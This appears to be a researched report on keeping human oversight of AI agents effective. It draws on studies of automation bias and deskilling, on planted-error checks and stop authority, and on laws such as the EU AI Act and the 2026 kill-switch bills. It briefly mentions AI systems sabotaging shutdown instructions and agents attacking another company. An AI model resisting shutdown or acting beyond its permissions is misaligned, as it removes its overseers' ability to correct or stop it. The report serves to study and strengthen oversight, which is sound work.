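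Suggestions can also help patients if they are good enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with AI-supported reading, in which software sorted the mammograms by risk and most went to a single radiologist. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings did not increase. Radiologists are open to automation bias, but here they did better with the software than two radiologists did without it. The benefit came from a system that was usually right and a sensible division of the work, neither of which helps much in the rare case where the system is wrong and the person has to notice.

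### When people and AI do better together

The mixed results from medicine fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is small by convention, and 0.5 is medium.

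People with AI did better than people alone (average g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. Combinations also did relatively better at creating content than at choosing among fixed options, and approving an action is a choice between two options.

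Most of these experiments predate today's language models, but newer ones show a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone, and the checks on the agents' work were small. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that this division of work may not be the cause.

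These averages do not apply directly to approval, which is usually arranged differently. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision and could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. If either a classifier or a person can block an action, adding the person cannot let through anything the classifier has stopped, though it adds delay and some needless refusals. This protection is lost if the person can overrule the classifier. In Anthropic's study, the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. They had not seen the classifier's warnings, and would surely have refused more commands if they had. But Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists shows that people do not reliably tell good advice from bad, so an operator should make it harder to overrule a block than to add one.

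### When the error is unfairness

Some wrong decisions, such as discriminatory ones, can look reasonable one at a time. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre's study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

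The fair system led to choices with less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers may therefore fail to correct a system because their goals differ from the system's, and paying closer attention would not fix that.

Approving decisions one at a time is also a poor way to find this kind of error. Refusing a loan to one woman may be justified, and reviewers can see the discrimination only by comparing hundreds of decisions. Similarly, if the hospital's agent always repaired one ward's servers last, an engineer might approve every repair without noticing the pattern, but a monthly table of waiting times by ward would reveal it.

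### Is a weak check better than none?

Requiring human approval may do harm if people often fail as reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies then legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. He argues that they also shift blame for failures from those who chose the system to the people who operate it.

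Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review that case. He was discussing decisions about people, such as benefits or bail, but the argument also applies to agents in critical operations. A hospital's managers and insurer could believe the database is safe because an engineer approves every switch, but that confidence has no basis if nobody has tested how many bad switches the engineer would catch. It could also lead the hospital to give the agent wider permissions than it would give an unsupervised one.

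One reply is that human review does more than catch errors. It also makes someone answerable for a decision (accountability) and lets the people affected challenge the decision and have it changed (contestability). A patient harmed by a wrong repair needs someone who can explain what happened and put it right, which a person might do and a classifier cannot, even though the classifier's catch rate is 89% and the person's is 13.6%.

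The reply is sound, but it supports a different kind of review from the one Anthropic tested. To answer for a decision or reverse it, a person needs the records, enough time to read them and the authority to act on what they find. An engineer who approves a command in a few seconds may have the authority, but not the records or the time. Accountability and contestability can also come after the action, when there is time for them, if the action can be reversed or the harm compensated. When neither is possible, as with a wrong drug dose, a review afterwards comes too late for the patient, so the hospital has to know how many errors its approval step catches before relying on it.

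## What keeps human overseers effective?

Engineers may catch a smaller share of errors as they tire during a shift and as they lose practice over the years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to cause both problems. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of its argument also applies to AI agents.

### What automation leaves for people

A designer who automates as much as possible leaves people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which are often rare and difficult. Automation also removes the everyday work through which people learned to handle such tasks. Before the hospital had an agent, its engineers repaired about 1,000 faults a year. Now they handle about 30, all of which either arose while the agent was down or got worse after it made a wrong repair.

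Bainbridge described several ways monitoring automation weakens operators. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. People also remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were relying on skills from earlier manual work, which the next generation would never acquire.

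Operators also need to know what the system is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant is running. The hospital's night engineer has no such time to prepare when an alarm goes off.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. Her paper is mainly an argument and does not measure how quickly skills fade.

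### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations that find at least one is a standard measure of quality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths, then used it on some days and not on others.

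The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

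Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

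Two other figures in the study make lost skill a less likely explanation. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%. AI usually raises detection in trials, so the patients or the pace of work may have changed, although this smaller fall could be due to chance. The doctors also did almost half of the later examinations without AI. People with an average of 27.6 years' experience seem unlikely to lose their skill within three months while still practising it so often. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and motivated without it. That would be a problem of attention, which more practice might not solve.

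A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of growths after they used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards.

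Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once people no longer expect help. The Norwegian trial's margin of error also allows for a modest loss among the experienced doctors, from 28.3% to about 23%. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a third study, which found no decline in unaided detection over three years. That study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software.

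People who oversee agents may be at greater risk of losing their skills than doctors who use AI in colonoscopy, because those doctors still perform the whole examination, while the hospital's engineers no longer do most of the repairs.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to follow a long, fast stream of plans, commands and results, often while doing their own work. They approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Over time, they also lose the knowledge they need to recognise mistakes, because the agent does the work that used to keep that knowledge fresh.

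The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies train many models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, and the company counts approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even harder. The paper does not show that this has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They accept that better explanations would help, but point out that people have to read them with the same limited attention.

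Their paper is a review and proposal with no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from people who used AI to write or program. The claim also combines tiredness with loss of skill, though a break can cure only the tiredness. Anthropic's approval study, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, supports the tiredness part. The evidence for loss of skill is weaker, as the colonoscopy studies show.

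The paper lists remedies that developers and the organisations using agents can apply, and recommends combining several. Most of the remedies come from older research on people and machines.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom encounter it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

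This is a problem for anyone reviewing a good agent's work. The table shows what would happen if an engineer reviewed 1,000 repairs and missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers.

| Share of repairs that are wrong | Wrong repairs | Share the engineer misses | Wrong repairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

A better agent still leaves fewer errors overall, but the engineer catches a smaller share of the errors it makes. When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of missed errors therefore falls only to about a fifth of what it was.

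Some of these misses are slips. In a 2007 experiment by Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff, most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later found that it persisted in harder searches. A few seconds' delay between approval and action, with a cancel button, would give engineers the same chance to correct a slip.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

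### Letting software pass on only the exceptions

Automatic screening can make errors much more common among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose software checks the hospital agent's 1,000 repairs a year, 20 of which are wrong, and sends the engineer only the ones it stops. If it stops 89% of the wrong repairs and 0.4% of the right ones, the engineer would see about 22 repairs a year, 18 of them wrong. Both rates come from Anthropic's tests of its classifier, though from different samples.

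The other two wrong repairs would be among the 978 that the software let through. Only about one in 500 of those would be wrong, and people are most likely to miss errors when they are that rare. It is still worth having an engineer check a random sample, because that may be the only way to discover a weakness in the screening software.

The best evidence for this division of work comes from medicine. In the Swedish mammography trial, software decided which images needed two radiologists. Sánchez reports that this screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the usual procedure, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. The evidence on AI agents is less complete. Anthropic compared its classifier with people but did not test people who saw only the exceptions. In Yan's small experiment, passing on fewer requests did not improve people's decisions.

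Screening can also make the remaining work harder. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a task can have this effect. An engineer who sees only suspicious repairs may forget what a normal one looks like, so reviewing the random sample also serves as practice.

### Reviewing plans instead of commands

An overseer who reviews an agent's whole plan makes one careful decision instead of twenty quick ones about single commands. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, but nobody has published how many dangerous plans they catch. An operator could measure this by planting a few dangerous plans and counting how many its overseers reject.

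People may also trust an approved plan too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Software can check more dependably than a person whether the agent is following the plan. If the plan was to restart server 7 and the agent tries to restart server 9, the software can block the command and refer it to the engineer. This only works if the plan names the servers, because a plan to "restart any unhealthy servers" would let the agent restart almost any server.

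### Making reviewers decide first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a machine's answer. In its simplest form, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, just as a second nurse calculates a dose before hearing the first nurse's answer. This also leaves a record of how often the person and the machine disagree.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three designs for reducing people's reliance on wrong AI advice. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One design made them decide before seeing the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. Participants relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when the advice was simply explained, but they still sometimes followed it. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced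 reliance most, so an operator should expect complaints.

Warnings and general training are easier to introduce but seem less dependable. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works and fails. He also notes that training people to resist their own biases has had inconsistent results.

The ingredient experiment did not involve agents, and choosing an ingredient is much quicker than diagnosing a server fault. If an independent diagnosis takes the hospital's engineer 20 minutes, doing one for every repair would take 333 hours a year and repeat most of the agent's work. Independent diagnosis makes more sense for rare and irreversible actions. For example, before displaying the agent's proposal to restore the records, the system could prompt the engineer to choose a backup and identify which entries would be lost. If the agent has chosen a different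 backup, the engineer has a reason to stop and check.

### Planting known errors

Airports use software called threat image projection to keep X-ray screeners alert. It occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, so screeners see threats more often. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener noticed it.

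Suppose the hospital's engineer reviews all 1,000 repairs a year and misses 30% of the 20 wrong ones, or six. The hospital then adds 90 planted errors, so the engineer sees 1,090 requests, of which 110, about 10%, are wrong. If the engineer's miss rate falls to 16%, as it did in the search experiment, about three real errors get through instead of six.

The extra 90 reviews cost $720 at $8 each, while catching 2.8 more wrong repairs saves $840 at $300 each, for a net gain of $120. But people who expect more errors also reject more correct actions. If the engineer wrongly refuses ten more repairs and each needs another $8 review, the gain shrinks to $40. For routine restarts, planting errors barely pays for itself by preventing mistakes. It would save much more on actions where a mistake costs thousands of dollars.

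Measuring the engineer's catch rate may be more useful than the extra catches. Without planted errors, the hospital knows how many mistakes the engineer caught but not how many got through. If the engineer catches 76 of the 90 planted errors, the catch rate is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 91%. That figure applies only while the planting continues, because the engineer will probably catch fewer errors once errors are rare again. To measure ordinary performance, the hospital would have to plant errors infrequently, as Evans and her colleagues did, and wait longer for a result.

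Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is a deletion, the engineer will learn to look for deletions. Copies of the agent's past mistakes would be better. As in Anthropic's study, approving a planted command must have no effect, and the system should stop planting errors during an emergency.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people still made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. The hospital can reduce this risk by telling engineers in advance that it plants errors and by identifying each one immediately after the answer, so that they don't blame the agent.

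Anthropic's approval study planted only one command per person, so it can't show whether regular planting would keep people alert to an AI agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors regularly and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

### Practice and drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, giving them time on a simulator. The hospital could switch the agent off for one in 20 daytime faults and have an engineer make the repair. If five engineers shared these repairs, each would make about ten a year.

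Overseers' practice should concentrate on diagnosis. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Likewise, an engineer may remember how to restart a server but have forgotten how to work out which server is causing a problem.

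Handling ordinary faults gives engineers no practice with rare ones. If a type of fault occurs once a year, each engineer on a team of five will meet it about once in five years. Teams can recreate the fault in a test environment as a drill, ideally without warning, and measure how long the engineer takes to find the cause. They can practise their manual fallback procedures in the same drill.

Drills cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that engineers often treat variation in how people work as a weakness to eliminate, even though procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt. A drill should sometimes include a fault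 for which the written procedure is wrong.

The evidence that practice keeps people who oversee AI agents effective is indirect. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that practice may not be enough to keep people attentive when they expect a machine to help.

### Limits on workload

European airport rules normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar breaks for people who oversee agents, along with rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long jobs. They do not say how long a session should last. The approval study suggests that 50 requests may already be too many, but it was not designed to find a limit. An operator can look for a limit by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

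Review times can give an earlier warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. If managers criticise fast approvals, an engineer can wait before clicking.

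Breaks and handovers require more staff. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or almost five people if each works an average of 35 hours a week after holidays and sick leave. A half-hour overlap at each of three daily shift changes, so that the next person can learn what the agent has been doing, raises the total to 178.5 hours, or just over five people. If reviewers spend only half of each shift on review, the hospital needs about ten people, although they can do other work in the remaining time. Handling the queue of requests may require still more people.

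### Authority to stop without penalty

Overseers also have to be willing to act on the problems they notice. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is about to cause $30,000 of damage. Stopping it would delay some repairs and cost $200. The expected damage is $1,500, so the engineer should stop the agent, even though 19 out of 20 such stops will prove unnecessary. If managers criticise every unnecessary stop, they will teach the engineer to let the agent continue.

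Formal permission to intervene may not be enough to make people do it. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and many promise not to blame them for doing so. But the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the approaches they continue end in a safe landing, which probably encourages them to continue the next time.

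A project in Michigan's intensive care units had more success. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a hygiene step while inserting a catheter into a large vein, except in an emergency. Bloodstream infections from these catheters fell by up to 66% over 18 months. The project also introduced a checklist, training and regular reports on infections, so it's unclear how much the nurses' authority contributed. But the rule was easy to apply because it specified the steps and exactly when nurses should intervene.

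For agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage careful review and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approvals. They have not tested either measure. The hospital could adopt both, and managers could judge engineers by their results on planted errors over several months rather than by whether any single stop was necessary. Drills could also include stopping the agent, so that engineers have done it several times without criticism before a real emergency.

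## What do laws and standards require?

A hospital can decide how to train its engineers and when they may stop the agent, but laws and standards can set a minimum. They can require that a person be able to intervene, which a working stop button would satisfy, or they can require evidence that intervention works, such as a measured stopping time or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Most rules and proposals for AI require only the ability to intervene.

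### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

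Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since even developers who knew of security incidents often approved actions carelessly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. At the hospital, for example, managers, not the agent's provider, decide how many requests an engineer answers in a shift.

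A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control and asylum. A lookalike can still mislead both people, much as duplicate agents fail on the same hard cases, and the rule sets no limit for such errors.

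*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, notes that providers must assess their oversight measures in documents they prepare before sale. Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers must catch or how quickly a stop must take effect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers are expected to do under the article, including interpreting outputs correctly and overriding decisions when necessary. Providers can document that a system has a stop button, but they need a test to find out whether an engineer would recognise when to press it.

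The organisation using a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that the Act gives the organisation no independent means of finding such risks. Public authorities can order a system to be withdrawn or recalled, but they have no power over the stop button. The Act also doesn't define a safe state. The hospital would have to define one itself, because stopping the agent is safe while the records are online but may be dangerous while they are offline.

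### Redundancy, infrastructure and the new dates

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Leaving the choice to the provider is reasonable, because duplicates that fail together add little protection. However, the article doesn't require a provider that relies on duplicates to show how often they fail together.

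AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk when it serves as a safety component, meaning that its failure could endanger health, safety or property. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the category covers such components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that can disconnect power lines would probably qualify, but one that only drafts reports for grid engineers probably would not.

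Hospitals and payment systems are not on that list, although other parts of the Act cover some medical devices, emergency triage and credit scoring. The hospital's agent repairs servers, so it might fall outside the high-risk rules even though its mistakes could lead to wrong drug doses. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) likewise conclude that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. They also consider its oversight rules poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

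The Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14's requirement for a stop button, do not apply yet. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, amendments in 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Standards that ask for a failure rate

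Functional-safety standards require more evidence. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that is rarely needed, each level limits how often the function may fail when called upon. The table adds the number of consecutive successful tests needed to show this at 95% confidence.

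| Level | Must fail less often than | Successful tests in a row | Time at one test a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| 2 | 1 time in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

The hospital could show by testing alone that its stop mechanism meets level 1 and perhaps level 2. For higher levels, engineers calculate the failure rate from records of component failures, the time between inspections and an allowance for failures with a common cause, which they often estimate with the beta-factor model.

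These calculations cover random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so the standard prescribes development and testing methods for it that become stricter at each level, rather than requiring a demonstrated failure rate. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

Newer documents from the international standards bodies address AI directly. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with non-AI safety functions. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it, and how to verify this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

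The integrity levels are also a rough benchmark for human approval, though the standard does not use them this way. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so neither would reach level 1.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from other allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no target for how reliably intervention must work.

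### The stop-button proposals of 2026

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A House draft is dated 13 July, so the disclosure added urgency but did not prompt the bill.

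The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn a company at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict, slow or shut down a system after incidents such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended AI conduct causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies that defy an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

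The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and officials could check this through audits and inspections. This is better evidence than a document written before sale. But as Anadolu Agency describes them, these checks follow an order, so a faulty stop mechanism might not be discovered until an emergency.

Rep. Ted Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress should act quickly because advanced models are already hacking other companies. In early October, the bill was still with a House subcommittee.

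In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would let the companies decide whether to press the button. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, which blocked the fast track but did not defeat the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could delay action.

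A California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to stop a model. An earlier state bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software company executive, reports that the government rejected it. Ministers argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to prevent misuse worldwide, but it has little bearing on whether a British hospital should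 be able to stop its own agent, as the NCSC's voluntary advice already recommends.

### Three objections to a stop button

Critics object that there is no single switch to press. TechRadar says a large organisation may run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and recommends being able to revoke one agent's access without disturbing the rest. Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly names a stop button, although TechRadar says the Act takes this more targeted approach and never mentions a red button. TechRadar's description is true of Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

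The House bill partly addresses this objection because it includes several measures short of a full shutdown. But Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. The bill doesn't cover the servers, the processors or the power supply. It also doesn't set an order for applying its measures.

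Another objection is that essential services may depend on the system that a government shuts down. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore Fable 5 until 1 July, 19 days later. If the hospital's main agent and standby had both used Fable 5, the order would have stopped both. A shutdown order can therefore cause a common-mode failure, and operators need a standby that does not depend on the same model.

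The House bill partly allows for this, because the rules under it could require developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may share the fault that led to the order, and it would not help if the developer had to shut down all its models.

Critics also ask who should have the authority to stop a system. IT Brew gives the example of AI built into business software, where either the software company or the customer's head of IT might claim that authority. Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider an order, and the government would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez notes that the bill responds to incidents that have already happened and sets neither a time limit for an order nor conditions for restarting. The bill could limit a disaster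 involving many customers of one developer, but the hospital has 15 minutes, so it would still need its own way to stop the agent.

The table compares what each instrument requires.

| Instrument | Status in early October 2026 | Must a person be able to intervene? | Evidence that intervention works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Written assessment, no required catch rate or stopping time |
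| AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | No, it covers robustness | None on whether backups fail independently |
| IEC 61508 | Binding where a law or contract adopts it | Only if the safety function relies on a person | Failure rates for hardware, prescribed methods for software |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Recommended | Testing recommended, no target |
| US House bill | In subcommittee | Yes, at the developer | Confirmation and audits after an order |
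| US Senate bill | Fast track blocked | Yes, at the developer | None reported |
| UK amendment | Rejected | No requirement in force | None |

### What the incident records show

Perez also studied how often anything stops an AI system that causes harm. He examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and excluded those in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A technical cut-off stopped it in real time in only 32 incidents. In the other 209, companies, hosting services, regulators or courts stopped it.

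This does not mean that stop mechanisms fail 80% of the time. The database collects reports of harm, so it probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did any. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes or misinformation, where there may be no running machine to switch off. Perez also seems to apply the term "stop" inconsistently. He counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe as a stop, but not a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child.

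Perez had two language models from different companies classify every incident separately. The models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been possible. He then rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five. As with duplicate agents, agreement between the models did not guarantee that they were right.

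In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. In 506 of those 632, the legal authority to require a stop was missing, not the technology. For agents, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents like the hospital's, so the study provides little evidence about what such agents usually lack.

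In the other 340 incidents, a means of stopping the system existed but nobody used it. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes, although a marked stop button was beside them. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A law that requires only a stop button would not have prevented this.

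Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart.

### Fallbacks that do not depend on AI

Because some stops will fail, Perez calls for fallbacks that work without AI. Equipment that an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. This would suit a machine that is safe when stationary, but an infusion pump would need a control that returns it to the last approved rate.

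He also proposes that the law should require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when AI is unavailable, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. Existing American rules on emergency planning and recovery don't require this. His proposal would also require tested offline copies of essential records and a delay before certain irreversible actions take effect, except where waiting would be dangerous.

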